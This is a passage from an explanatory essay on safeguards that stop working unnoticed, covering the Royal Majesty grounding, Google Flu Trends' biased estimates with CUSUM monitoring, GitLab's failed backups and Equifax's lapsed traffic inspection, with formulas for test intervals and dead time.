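At a correlation of 0.99, the two positions typically differ by less than the 200-metre limit, even though each is typically a kilometre out. So a check can become almost useless well before its two sources are identical.

Whether a check is independent also depends on the fault. A second GPS receiver with its own antenna would have revealed the broken cable, but a problem with the satellites could have affected both receivers. Loran-C used neither the cable nor the satellites.

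### Checks by the crew

When the receiver lost the satellites, it gave a warning chirp for about a second, roughly as loud as a wristwatch, and then showed DR and SOL in small letters for the rest of the voyage. The receiver was in the chart room, behind a wall and about 15 feet from the console where the officer on watch normally sat. It also had a switch for a louder external alarm, which the installer had not connected. All the officers testified that they had not seen the letters, although they knew what DR and SOL meant.

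The crew's experience with poor GPS reception probably made this failure harder for them to notice. Reception had often been poor, which they called "chopping". It usually set off the autopilot's alarm and made the map on the radar screen jump, so they had learned to recognise bad GPS data by these signs. Neither sign appeared on this voyage. Majesty Cruise Line had moved the antenna four months earlier to reduce the chopping, and complaints had fallen.

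The captain required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plot agreed with the electronic map, which used the same coordinates. A company circular told them to check the position at least every 30 minutes but did not specify how.

The Loran-C receiver was also in the chart room. The second officer, who had the last watch, regarded it as a backup in case GPS failed and did not compare the two. By Austin's reckoning, the two receivers' latitudes never differed by more than about 5 minutes of arc, but the difference in longitude grew steadily to about 25 minutes. An officer who looked only at latitude could have missed most of the error.

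The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This is hard to believe, because steady drift would have put the ship about 14 miles west of the GPS position by 17:00. Loran-C showed the correct location after the grounding, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier. The Board concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

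Buoys were an independent check, and the captain asked about them repeatedly. The BA buoy marked the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected BA to be, and by 19:20 the ship had passed it. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. The target was probably the AR buoy, which marks the southeast corner of the shoals and lies 15 miles west-southwest of BA. By coincidence, the ship had drifted almost exactly the distance between the two buoys. When the captain asked, the chief officer said that the ship had passed BA, but not that he had been unable to confirm it.

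The next buoy, BB, never appeared, but the second officer twice told the captain that he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. The captain was asking about the buoy to check the ship's navigation, but the second officer based his answer on the GPS.

Lookouts also told the second officer about a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water straight ahead. The red lights were on Nantucket radio towers that are not generally visible from the shipping lanes. He acknowledged each report but did nothing, much as some AI agents continue with a plan after an observation has contradicted it. His radar was set to a 6-mile range, so it did not show the island, which was about 10 miles away.

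The fishermen's radio call included the cruise ship's position. The NTSB thinks it reasonable that the second officer did not respond, because the call did not sound urgent and the position was about 17 miles from where he believed the ship was. If he heard the call, the position error would have made it seem meant for another ship.

The simplest check was the depth alarm. The crew normally set it to sound when there were less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but in port they set it to zero to stop it from sounding continuously. Nobody changed it back after leaving Bermuda, so it could hardly have sounded before the ship touched the bottom. The ship crossed several shallow areas without an alarm, and the NTSB estimates that the usual setting could have given up to 40 minutes' warning.

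At about 22:20 the ship veered, and the captain ran to the bridge. He switched on the other radar, set to a 12-mile range, saw Nantucket and ordered a hard right turn. The ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

### Causes and recommendations

The NTSB names four parts of the probable cause. The officers relied too much on automation, Majesty Cruise Line failed to train them adequately, the bridge system and its operating procedures had design faults, and the second officer failed to act on several signs that the ship was off course.

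Austin objects that this puts automation before basic seamanship. He thinks the main cause was the failure to use all the available information, and that any one of several routine checks would have alerted the crew. His criticism applies more to the NTSB's short statement of probable cause than to its full report, which describes the missed checks at length and concludes that two of the officers did not follow good watchkeeping practice.

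In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) reconstruct the accident from the crew's perspective and argue that automation changes the nature of human work as well as the number of errors. That perspective makes the second officer's behaviour easier to understand, though it does not excuse his false report. The GPS coordinates, the map, the paper chart and the chief officer's account of the buoy all supported the same position, but the map and chart repeated the GPS coordinates, and the chief officer had relied on GPS to identify the buoy.

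*A WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident* (Husemann, Ladkin and colleagues, 2003) uses a method that tests, for each pair of events, whether one would have happened without the other. Its diagram shows three separate causes for the failure to correct the error: the crew's checks, the depth alarm and the bridge system. If any of these had worked in time, the ship could probably have avoided the shoal. The paper also describes an hourly comparison of GPS and Loran-C as standard procedure, but the NTSB found that the company's circular did not require one.

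The NTSB recommended that bridge systems use several independent position receivers, compare their data, and alert the crew to significant differences or invalid data. It asked manufacturers for alarms that continue until someone silences them. It asked Majesty Cruise Line to provide formal training and stop running navigation cables where people could damage them. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise industry's international council, also called for *failure modes and effects analysis*, in which engineers work through how each part could fail and what would happen next. The Board wanted shipowners to repeat this analysis whenever connected equipment changed, and thought the analysis would probably have exposed the Royal Majesty's faults in advance.

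Majesty Cruise Line replaced the receiver with one that could not use dead reckoning. If the new receiver lost the satellites, it would leave the position blank. The autopilot could detect this and should sound its alarm immediately.

The data standard also changed. Version 2.3 added a field for the receiver's mode, with the letter E for dead reckoning, according to the documentation for GPSD, a program that reads data from GPS receivers. The documentation attributes the field to the needs of the US aviation regulator, not to this accident. Trimble's *NMEA-0183 message*, a receiver manufacturer's documentation, specifies that the position's status must also read "not valid" in that mode. But the Royal Majesty's receiver had already marked its data as invalid in 1995, and a clearer label helps only if the device receiving the data reads it.

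## Google Flu Trends: a forecast fed by a changing data source

Google Flu Trends was an online service that estimated how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu symptoms, based on what people searched for on Google. Google launched it in November 2008 and closed it in August 2015. Unlike the Royal Majesty's alarm, which could only compare the ship's estimated position with another estimate, Flu Trends had an independent check, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published official figures every week of the flu season. But for most of the service's life, Google used those figures only to build its models and to review them after each season, so its estimates could stay too high for months.

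### From searches to doctors' visits

The CDC figures come from doctors across the country, who report what share of their patients' visits are for flu-like illness. Collecting and processing the reports takes one to two weeks. Google could count searches within about a day, so its engineers tried to estimate the CDC figure before it came out. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe the model, which is a single equation:

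$\text{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon$

Here $P$ is the share of visits for flu-like illness, $Q$ is the share of searches that are flu-related, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The logit of a share $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the logarithm of its odds. The engineers estimated $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ from data for 2003 to 2007 and then kept them fixed.

The model calculated each week's estimate separately, so one week's error did not carry over to the next. But the equation itself could go out of date, because it assumed that a given share of flu searches always meant the same share of sick patients.

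To decide which searches counted as flu-related, the team started with the 50 million most common queries and no list of medical words. They fitted the equation to each query separately in each of nine regions, which made 450 million models, and ranked the queries by how well their estimates matched CDC figures held back from the fitting. They then combined queries from the top of the list, and the match was best with 45. It dropped steeply when they added the 81st, "oscar nominations", which people search for in winter whether or not they have flu. On 42 weeks of data that the team had not used before, the correlation with the CDC figures averaged 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match in the pattern of rises and falls.

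With 50 million candidates, some queries will match the flu data by accident. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 article in Science, David Lazer and colleagues object that the team had only 1,152 data points for choosing among them, and that the first model was "part flu detector, part winter detector". They say the developers had to weed out searches about high school basketball. That seems a little unfair, since by Ginsberg and colleagues' account those searches ranked below the automatic cut-off and all 45 chosen queries were related to flu. But even a relevant query such as "pneumonia" can partly track winter, and the data used to build the model included no flu outbreak in any other season.

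### Too low in 2009, then too high

In spring 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1 or swine flu, reached the United States. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that Flu Trends missed this first wave completely. Nationally, flu-like illness peaked at 2.7% of visits, while the model's estimate peaked at 1.5%, which was no higher than normal for the time of year. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while the model's estimate for New York State was 1.4%.

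*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a joint evaluation by Google and the CDC, traced much of the shortfall to searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia. These searches made up 48% of the model's search volume, and people made fewer of them than in an ordinary flu season. From March to December 2009 the estimates were 1.4 percentage points too low on average. That September, Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 queries. Most of its search volume was about flu symptoms, and the new model tracked the autumn wave well.

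The new model later erred in the other direction. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues counted 100 overestimates in the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013 (*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, 2014). If the weekly errors had been independent and equally likely to be high or low, there would have been about 54 overestimates, give or take 5. Errors in neighbouring weeks were related, which makes long runs in one direction more likely, but 100 is still very far from 54.

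The worst week began on 13 January 2013, when Flu Trends estimated that 10.56% of visits were for flu-like illness and the CDC reported 4.52%. Both figures appear in *GOOGLE DISEASE TRENDS* (2013), by Google engineers Copeland, Romano and colleagues. Nature's report at the time, *When Google got flu wrong*, described the overestimate as "almost double" because it compared the two peaks, which fell in different weeks. Olson and colleagues put the peaks at 10.6% for Flu Trends and 6.1% for the CDC.

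Copeland and colleagues say they cared mainly about when a season starts and peaks, and less about its size. Flu Trends did badly on timing too that winter. By Olson and colleagues' measure, it signalled the start eight weeks early and the peak three weeks late.

Yet the estimates correlated strongly with the CDC figures ($R^2 = 0.90$ for that season). Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, not whether their levels match, so an estimate that was always double the truth would score 1. An evaluator who relied on correlation would have missed the bias.

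A much simpler forecast was available. It assumes that flu this week depends on flu two weeks ago, the latest week for which the CDC figure is reliably out:

$\text{flu}_t = \alpha + \beta\,\text{flu}_{t-2}$

A slightly fuller version adds the two weeks before that and the time of year. In the Science article, this version estimated the current week with an average error of 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Flu Trends, even though its official data were older than Google's estimates.

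### News coverage or the search engine?

Google attributed the error to news coverage. In January 2013 New York State declared a public health emergency, and Copeland and colleagues think the heavy coverage led worried but healthy people to search for flu. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned of this in 2009. The service had software to remove sudden jumps in searches, but the engineers had designed it for short spikes because news stories usually raised searches for only three to seven days. It did not remove a rise that lasted all winter.

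Lazer and his co-authors attribute Flu Trends' errors more to changes in Google's search engine than to news about flu. Google reported in June 2011 that it had started suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever and cough. A person who typed "flu" might click on a suggested search for flu treatments, and the model would count another flu search. Using a public Google tool, Lazer and his co-authors found that searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold closely tracked Flu Trends' errors.

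The timing supports them, because the run of overestimates began well before the winter of 2012–13. In the first week of 2012 the estimate was already about 65% too high, but flu was so rare that the gap was only 1.13 percentage points and attracted little attention. Google's chart comparing news coverage with the error cannot resolve the question, because its news data seem to begin only in 2010.

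They also argue that the 2009 model had coped with heavy coverage of bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because Google built that model from data up to September 2009, which included the bird flu scare and the first swine flu wave. Only the autumn wave tested the model on data it had not been fitted to.

Copeland and colleagues also retrained the same kind of model on data from 2003 to 2012 and applied it to the worst week. The estimate fell from 10.56% to 8.21%, which removed about two fifths of the error. A lasting change in 2011 or early 2012 could explain that part, since the retrained model would have learned from it. The rest must have come from something the older data did not contain. News coverage is a good candidate, though Google also kept changing its search engine during 2012. Google reduced the influence of news coverage for the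 following season, but Flu Trends was still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and its peak was about 30% above the CDC's.

Both explanations are probably partly right, with changes to the search engine causing much of the steady bias and the news causing much of the January peak. Outsiders could not test this properly because Google kept the list of queries secret. Google had reason to do so, because searches for one of the queries rose immediately when The New York Times printed it in 2008.

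### Changes in data and in their meaning

Statisticians call a change in a model's inputs *covariate shift*, and a change in the relation between inputs and outcome *concept drift*. Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, apply both terms to models that use glucose sensor data. In Flu Trends, covariate shift occurs when more people catch flu and search for it. The equation still holds, and the estimate rises correctly. Concept drift occurs when news coverage prompts healthy people to search, because the equation no longer holds once the same number of searches corresponds to fewer patients.

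A system's inputs can also change because someone changes how the data is produced. When a search page suggests "flu treatment", the number of searches for that phrase can rise even though people are no sicker and no more worried than before. In the model's input data, this looks just like concept drift. But a company knows when it makes such a change, so Google's engineers could have compared Flu Trends' errors before and after each update to the search page, although they had no similar record of changes in public anxiety.

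Monitoring the inputs alone would not have been enough, because an unusually high number of flu searches might have meant a severe epidemic, which the service existed to detect. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which treats changes in the population and in the data pipeline as separate mechanisms, notes that drift in the inputs is only weakly correlated with loss of accuracy. A known change in the source is not a reliable sign of trouble either. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of hospital models, two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for troponin without any detectable shift in the data. At another hospital, the data did shift when staff changed how many tests of two other kinds they ran.

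### Adding up the weekly errors

To find the bias, someone had to subtract each CDC figure from Google's estimate when it arrived. An outsider did this with public data. Winstein (2013), in *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*, charted a gap of 6.3 percentage points for the worst week, using data available a week after it ended. (The CDC figure for that week later rose slightly.)

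Anyone would notice a gap that large. To catch a small bias early, a monitoring program can add up successive errors with the *cumulative sum* rule, or CUSUM:

$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + d_n - k)$

Here $d_n$ is the error in week $n$ divided by the usual standard deviation of the errors, and $k$ is an allowance for noise. The program raises an alarm when $S$ goes above a threshold $h$. If the estimates are unbiased, the allowance keeps bringing $S$ back towards zero. $S$ never goes below zero, so a run of low estimates cannot hide a later run of high ones.

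With $k=0.5$ and a bias of one standard deviation, $S$ rises by half a unit a week on average. If $h=5$, detection takes about ten weeks. An alarm that sounded only when a single week's estimate was more than three standard deviations too high would take about 44 weeks on average to catch the same bias.

The drawback is an occasional false alarm. The table gives the average number of weeks until an alarm, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed.

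| Bias (standard deviations) | Weeks to alarm if h = 4 | Weeks to alarm if h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 340 | 930 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 38 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |

At $h=5$, there would have been one false alarm in about 18 years. Lowering the threshold to 4 would have caught the bias two weeks sooner but made false alarms almost three times as frequent. Flu Trends eventually covered 29 countries, and weekly checks on all of them would have produced between one and two false alarms a year even at $h=5$. The actual number would have been higher because Flu Trends' errors tended to persist from one week to the next. The engineers would have needed to set $h$ by testing different values on past errors.

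Copeland and colleagues report that Flu Trends had an average error of 0.30 percentage points before the 2012–13 season, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.38 if the errors were normally distributed. Allowing for the CDC's delay, a bias of that size starting in late August 2011 would typically have set off the rule's alarm in November, fourteen months before the worst week. If the early bias was half as large, the alarm would have come the following spring or summer.

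Even a CUSUM started from zero in late December 2012 would have given some warning. The errors in the weeks starting 23 and 30 December were 1.83 and 3.97 points, or about 5 and 11 standard deviations, so $S$ would have passed 5 in the second week. On its usual schedule, the CDC published that week's figure on 11 January, two days before the worst week began.

Google actually reviewed the model less often. In *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, Stefansen (2014) says that the company let the model run through each season and evaluated it at the end. He also says that Google retrained it once a year, as Cook and colleagues had said in 2011. But the 2013 paper, which Stefansen co-wrote, says that Google had skipped annual updates because the 2009 version kept performing well.

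### Correcting the forecast with late data

The same comparison can also correct the estimates. The simplest method is to subtract the latest known error. Subtracting the error from two weeks earlier gives the following results for the worst weeks of January 2013.

| Week starting | CDC figure | Google's estimate | Estimate after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 4.33% | 10.11% | 8.28% |
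| 13 January | 4.52% | 10.56% | 6.59% |
| 20 January | 4.22% | 9.41% | 3.63% |

The correction lags while the error grows and overshoots slightly once the error starts to shrink, but by the second week it has removed about two thirds of the error.

Lazer and colleagues propose a more careful model that combines Google's current estimate, the CDC figure from two weeks ago, Google's errors from two and three weeks ago, and the time of year, with weights learned from past data. In the Science article's test, a combined model of this kind had an average error of 0.232 percentage points. This was less than half of Flu Trends' 0.486 and a quarter below the error of a forecast from CDC data alone. The searches were therefore useful once their bias was corrected.

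In 2013–14, after Google revised its model, the combined version cut the average national error from 0.211 to 0.085. With only about thirty weeks of data, this improvement was not statistically significant, but the improvement across the CDC's reporting regions was.

A model that must be recalibrated with official figures every few weeks cannot replace them, and it is of little use in a country that has none. Errors in those figures also carry over into the model's estimates. During the first weeks of swine flu, for example, people with mild symptoms were more willing to see a doctor, which raised the CDC's figures without more people being ill.

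For the 2014–15 season, Google adopted the idea and launched an American model that took in CDC data during the season. It closed the public website in August 2015. Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) announced that the company would instead supply its search data to research groups and the CDC to build their own models. The company told MobiHealthNews that it had not lost confidence in the data's accuracy. A later outside model, ARGO, recalibrated its search terms against CDC figures from the previous two years. According to a summary in The Living Library, an online digest, ARGO's estimates for March 2009 to July 2015 were clearly more accurate than those of Flu Trends.

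### When the outcome arrives later still

Flu forecasters learn the official figure within a fortnight, but hospitals often wait much longer to find out whether a prediction was right, which delays both CUSUM and recalibration. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation, chosen because nobody had retrained them or altered their thresholds. The performance of all four drifted from its level in pre-deployment testing.

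The systems' *calibration*, the match between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurred, usually worsened first. Their ability to rank patients by risk often lasted longer. Flu Trends had a similar pattern in 2012–13, when its estimates rose and fell with the official figures but at the wrong level.

The decline was more strongly associated with changes in which data were available, and when they arrived, than with changes in the patients. Missing inputs and late data, which a hospital can measure on the day of the prediction, also gave warning before the outcomes were known. This is an observational study of four anonymous systems in one organisation, so it cannot establish that the data problems caused the decline, and other hospitals may differ.

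A model's measured accuracy can fall because the outcome it predicts has become rarer, rather than because its data feed has changed. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a program that scores more than five million US veterans for their risk of death or a hospital stay within 90 days. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who died or were hospitalized in that period fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between the 2016 and 2020 scores. But the share among all patients also fell, from 3.8% to 3.0%, mostly between the 2018 and 2019 scores. The top tenth contained about 48% of the cases in both 2016 and 2020, so the algorithm was picking out high-risk patients almost as well as before, and the rarer outcomes explain nearly all of the fall.

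## GitLab's backups and Equifax's traffic inspection: safeguards that had stopped working

Google could compare each flu estimate with an official figure a week or two later, but a company only finds out whether a backup works by restoring data from it. It can therefore go for months without noticing that its backups are useless. GitLab, which hosts software projects for programmers, discovered this on 31 January 2017, when an engineer accidentally deleted most of its main database. That July, the American credit bureau Equifax renewed an expired certificate and found that attackers had been taking personal data from its network for weeks, while the device meant to detect them let their traffic through uninspected.

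### GitLab's missing copies

GitLab.com ran on one primary database server. A secondary server continuously copied the primary's changes so it could take over if the primary failed. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), heavy load that evening made the secondary fall so far behind that the copying stopped. Part of the load came from spam, and part from a background job that was deleting a GitLab employee's account because a troll had reported it for abuse.

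To restart the copying, the engineers had to empty the secondary's data directory and transfer the whole database again. After they emptied it, the transfer program seemed to hang, printing nothing useful. It was waiting for the primary to start sending, which is normal, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's manual explained this clearly. One engineer suspected leftover files and, at about 23:30 UTC, tried to delete the directory again but ran the command on the primary by mistake. The engineer stopped it within a second or two, but only about 4.5 GB of around 300 GB remained, GitLab (2017) reported in its first account of the incident.

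The engineers then looked for the daily backup. A program called pg_dump was supposed to export the database, and GitLab stored the result on Amazon's S3 service, but the storage area was empty. GitLab's database ran on PostgreSQL 9.6, while the backup job used pg_dump 9.2, which stops with an error when run on a database from a different major version. GitLab's installation package chose the pg_dump version by checking the database files on the same machine. The backup job ran on an application server, which had no database files, so the package defaulted to 9.2.

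GitLab does not say when the dumps began to fail. Its system automatically deleted old backups after some time. If earlier dumps had worked, GitLab would still have had a usable but ageing backup after the fault began, until the clean-up deleted the last good copy.

Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where GitLab rented its servers, could also take a daily snapshot of an entire disk. GitLab used these snapshots for its file servers but not for its database servers, because it assumed that its other backups were sufficient. Its false belief about the dumps had therefore helped to persuade it to do without another safeguard. (The snapshots could also be very slow to restore. One had taken more than a week.)

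GitLab still had a different kind of disk snapshot, which it took daily to refresh its staging environment, a copy of the site where engineers try out changes. The scheduled snapshot was more than 22 hours old, but an engineer had happened to take another by hand at about 17:20 to test a way of spreading the database load. GitLab restored that copy and lost about six hours of changes, which it estimates affected 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. (The postmortem gives the end of the lost period as both 23:30 and midnight.) The programmers' code survived because GitLab stored it separately.

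A working daily dump might not have saved more data, because it would have been twelve hours old on average. The manual snapshot gave GitLab a better result than it could have expected from its official backup procedure.

GitLab's snapshots were the backup method that worked, probably because staff relied on them every day. If the snapshots had stopped loading into the staging environment, engineers would have noticed that they were testing on old data, whereas nobody used the dumps day to day.

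### Alerts that never arrived

GitLab had set its scheduled jobs to send an email if they failed. But it had not set up these emails for DMARC, a standard that lets a mail server refuse messages whose sender it cannot verify, so the receiving server rejected them. The backup job had no other way of reporting an error, so nobody received its correct warning. This differs from the failure on the Royal Majesty, where the alarm worked but had no independent information.

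When a system sends a message only after a failure, silence can mean either that the job succeeded or that the message got lost. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the backups are broken and, independently, a 20% chance that warning emails are not getting through. After one silent night, the chance that the backups are broken is

$\dfrac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%$

If both faults persist, another hundred nights without a failure email leave the figure at 2.2%, because a broken email channel would have blocked the emails on all of those nights. Staff who grow more confident with each quiet week are counting the same evidence more than once.

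A very long silence can even suggest that the channel has failed. If a company's scheduled jobs average one error a month between them, the chance that a working channel would stay silent for a whole year is only about six in a million. The manager of the soup shop could reason similarly after a day without a sale.

It is better to send a message after every success and have a separate monitor raise an alarm when the message is late. A broken channel then causes a false alarm, which someone will investigate, instead of silence. After the incident, GitLab started monitoring its backups and published a dashboard showing the state of its dumps. GitLab had suspended the dump job while it rebuilt its secondary servers, so when the postmortem appeared on 10 February, anyone could see on the dashboard that the newest dump was three days old.

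Equifax's breach also involved a warning that failed to reach the right people. In March 2017 a US government team published a notice about a flaw in software that Equifax used. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog that had investigated the Patriot failure, says that Equifax forwarded the notice to an outdated list of administrators, so the people responsible for installing the fix never received it. A scan of the network a week later missed the flaw, and attackers later used it to enter the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports.

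### Equifax's expired certificate

Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of malicious activity. The device needed a valid digital certificate, an electronic credential with an expiry date, to inspect encrypted traffic. Equifax let the certificate expire, and from then on the device passed encrypted traffic without inspecting it. Attackers began taking data on 13 May 2017 and continued for about 76 days.

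On 29 July, an administrator doing routine equipment checks replaced the certificate. Inspection restarted, and the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion. According to Kabanov and Madnick's *Applying the Lessons from the Equifax Cybersecurity Incident* (2021), the suspicious traffic was going to an address in China, where Equifax did not operate. Equifax blocked it, found more suspicious activity and took the website offline the next day. The final count of people affected was 148 million, or 56% of American adults, according to *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), a report by the House Oversight Committee's majority staff.

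The investigators disagree about how long inspection had been off. GAO says the certificate expired about ten months before the breach. Counting back from 13 May, that puts the expiry in July 2016 and leaves about a year without inspection. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), the summary that accompanied its report, gives 19 months, which would put the expiry around the end of 2015. Kabanov and Madnick date the expiry to November 2016, about nine months before the discovery.

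The figures may refer to different certificates. The committee found that Equifax had let more than 300 expire, including 79 for monitoring domains that were critical to its business. GAO relied on statements from Equifax without independently verifying them, while Kabanov and Madnick drew mainly on the House report, a Senate report and a lawsuit by the state of Indiana. None of the three accounts explains the discrepancy, but in all of them inspection had stopped months before the theft began.

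Kabanov and Madnick also list eight safeguards that could have prevented or limited the attack. Five were missing, and they could not establish whether Equifax had a sixth. The remaining two, software repairs and traffic inspection, were present but failed. A manager going through such a list would notice the missing safeguards and might plan to add them, but would mark the inspection device as present.

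If the device had blocked traffic it could not inspect, the dispute website would presumably have stopped working when the certificate expired, and someone would have renewed it quickly. But that design causes an outage whenever a certificate lapses. Equifax had 300 expired certificates, so it could have had many outages, though these would also have forced it to keep better track of its certificates.

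### What accumulates

In the soup shop, every stolen can makes the record less accurate, but a safeguard that has stopped working may do no harm until there is an accident or an attack. The potential loss can still grow in the meantime.

When daily backups work, a deletion can destroy at most about a day's work. Once they stop, the potential loss grows by a day's work every day, while staff still believe the newest copy is less than a day old. The gap between the believed and actual age of that copy follows the recurrence with a feedback factor of 1 and a bias of one day per day. A single successful backup would reduce the potential loss to almost nothing.

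Traffic inspection is different, because a device that is off for a year causes no loss if nobody attacks during that time. Once an intruder arrives, losses accumulate until someone notices. Restarting inspection stops further losses but cannot recover the data already stolen.

How often serious losses happen depends on how often the safeguard is needed and what share of the time it is broken. Suppose a company needs its backup once every five years on average. If the backup is broken 2% of the time, the company will need a backup and not have a working one about once in 250 years. If it is broken 20% of the time, this will happen about once in 25 years.

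This calculation assumes that accidents are unrelated to the state of the safeguards. At GitLab they were related, because the overload that stopped the copying also led the engineers to empty the secondary server and then, by mistake, the primary. Having several safeguards also helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If three safeguards were each not working 20% of the time and failed independently, all three would be out at once only 0.8% of the time. But GitLab concluded that nobody had tested its backups because nobody was responsible for them, and that kind of neglect tends to affect every safeguard at once.

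### How much of the time a safeguard is dead

*Functional safety* is the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, such as the emergency shutdown valves in chemical plants. A shutdown valve may stand open for years, and while open, a seized valve looks the same as a working one. Engineers therefore operate the valve at regular intervals to find hidden failures, a procedure they call a *proof test*.

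Suppose that a safeguard fails at random at a rate of $\lambda$ times a year, and that staff test it every $T$ years and repair it immediately if necessary. When $\lambda T$ is small, it is roughly the chance of a failure between two tests. The failure is about equally likely to occur at any moment in the interval, so it stays hidden for $T/2$ on average. The expected dead time per interval is therefore $\lambda T \times T/2$. Dividing by the length of the interval gives the share of time without protection:

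$U \approx \dfrac{\lambda T}{2}$

With one failure every two years ($\lambda = 0.5$) and monthly tests ($T = 1/12$), $U$ is about 2%, or a little over a week per year. The exact formula for a constant failure rate is

$U = 1 - \dfrac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$

and the difference matters when tests are rare. If staff test the same safeguard only every four years, the approximation gives 100%, while the correct figure is 57%.

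Few tests can detect every kind of failure. In a chemical plant, for example, closing a shutdown valve completely may stop production, so engineers often move it only part of the way. This shows that the valve has not seized, but not that it would seal when fully closed. If the regular test detects a share $C$ of failures, and the others come to light only every $T_2$ years, perhaps in a major overhaul, then

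$U \approx \dfrac{C\lambda T}{2} + \dfrac{(1-C)\lambda T_2}{2}$

With monthly tests that detect 80% of failures and an overhaul every four years, the two terms are about 1.7% and 20%. Their sum is slightly too high, as the exact method gives 19%. The safeguard is down for about nine times as long as the simple formula gives, almost entirely because the monthly tests cannot detect a fifth of failures.

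The table gives exact values for a safeguard that fails once every two years on average.

| Time between tests | Dead time if tests find all failures | Dead time if tests find 80%, the rest every four years |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 21% | 32% |
| One month | 2.1% | 19% |
| One week | 0.5% | 18% |
| One day | 0.07% | 18% |

In the last column, testing daily instead of monthly takes about thirty times as many tests but reduces the dead time by little more than one percentage point. A monthly test that found 95% of failures would reduce the dead time to about 7%.

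The international standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, sets four levels of reliability for protective systems. For systems that operators rarely need, even the lowest level requires the average chance of failure when needed to be below 10%. A safeguard that isn't working 2% of the time would meet that requirement, but one that isn't working 19% of the time would not.

The formula assumes that failures occur at random, which does not describe either company's fault very well. GitLab's dumps failed because of incompatible versions, so the best time to test them was right after a software change. Equifax's certificate had a known expiry date, and a calendar reminder would have taken less effort than any test. Periodic tests are still necessary for faults that nobody has anticipated, and they would have caught these too. Even if the certificate expired as late as November 2016, a quarterly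 test of encrypted traffic would have exposed the problem by the end of February, more than two months before the attackers began taking data.

### Testing the whole safeguard

A "job completed" message shows only that a program finished without reporting an error. The backup file may still be incomplete, or nobody may have the password. In a restore test, staff load the latest backup onto a spare machine and compare it with the live database, for example by counting the records and checking the date of the newest one. GitLab's staff would have found the empty storage area the first time they ran such a test.

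A restore test also shows how long recovery takes and what is missing from the copy. GitLab copied data from the main site to staging every day, but nobody had timed a transfer in the other direction. It took about 18 hours, because the cheap disks GitLab had chosen for staging were limited to around 60 megabits per second. The staging copy also lacked webhooks, the settings that notify other programs when something happens in a project. GitLab routinely removed them from staging so that tests would not trigger them, and the engineers had to recover them from a separate copy of the snapshot.

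For traffic inspection, the equivalent is for staff to send harmless traffic containing a pattern that the device should flag, then check that an alarm reaches the person on duty. At Equifax, the test traffic would have had to be encrypted, because an unencrypted message might have set off the alarm even while encrypted traffic passed uninspected.

The test should also cover the alert channel. If someone at GitLab had deliberately made a dump fail and waited for the warning email, the missing email would have revealed the DMARC problem. A test that checked only whether the job sent its warnings would have passed, because the job did send them.

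Such tests have drawbacks. A restore takes up a machine and an engineer's time, and the restored copy contains users' data, so it needs the same protection as the original. Planted events take up security staff's attention, and if there are too many, staff may start to dismiss real alarms as tests. A proof test can also introduce a fault, for instance when a technician switches off a protective device to test it and forgets to switch it back on.

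The formula for dead time can help to decide how often to test. If each test costs $c$, and being unprotected costs an average of $D$ per year, the total yearly cost is

$\dfrac{c}{T} + \dfrac{D\lambda T}{2}$

which is lowest when

$T = \sqrt{\dfrac{2c}{\lambda D}}$

Suppose a restore test costs $500, and a company has one serious deletion every five years, which would cost $1 million without a backup. Then $D$ is $200,000 a year. With one backup failure every two years, the best interval between tests is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. The company then spends $5,000 a year on tests and loses another $5,000 a year on average to the remaining risk. Because the best interval grows with the square root of the test's cost, a test that costs four times as much should run half as often. But the formula assumes that the test finds every failure, and a cheap test that misses a fifth of them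 could cost more overall than a thorough one.

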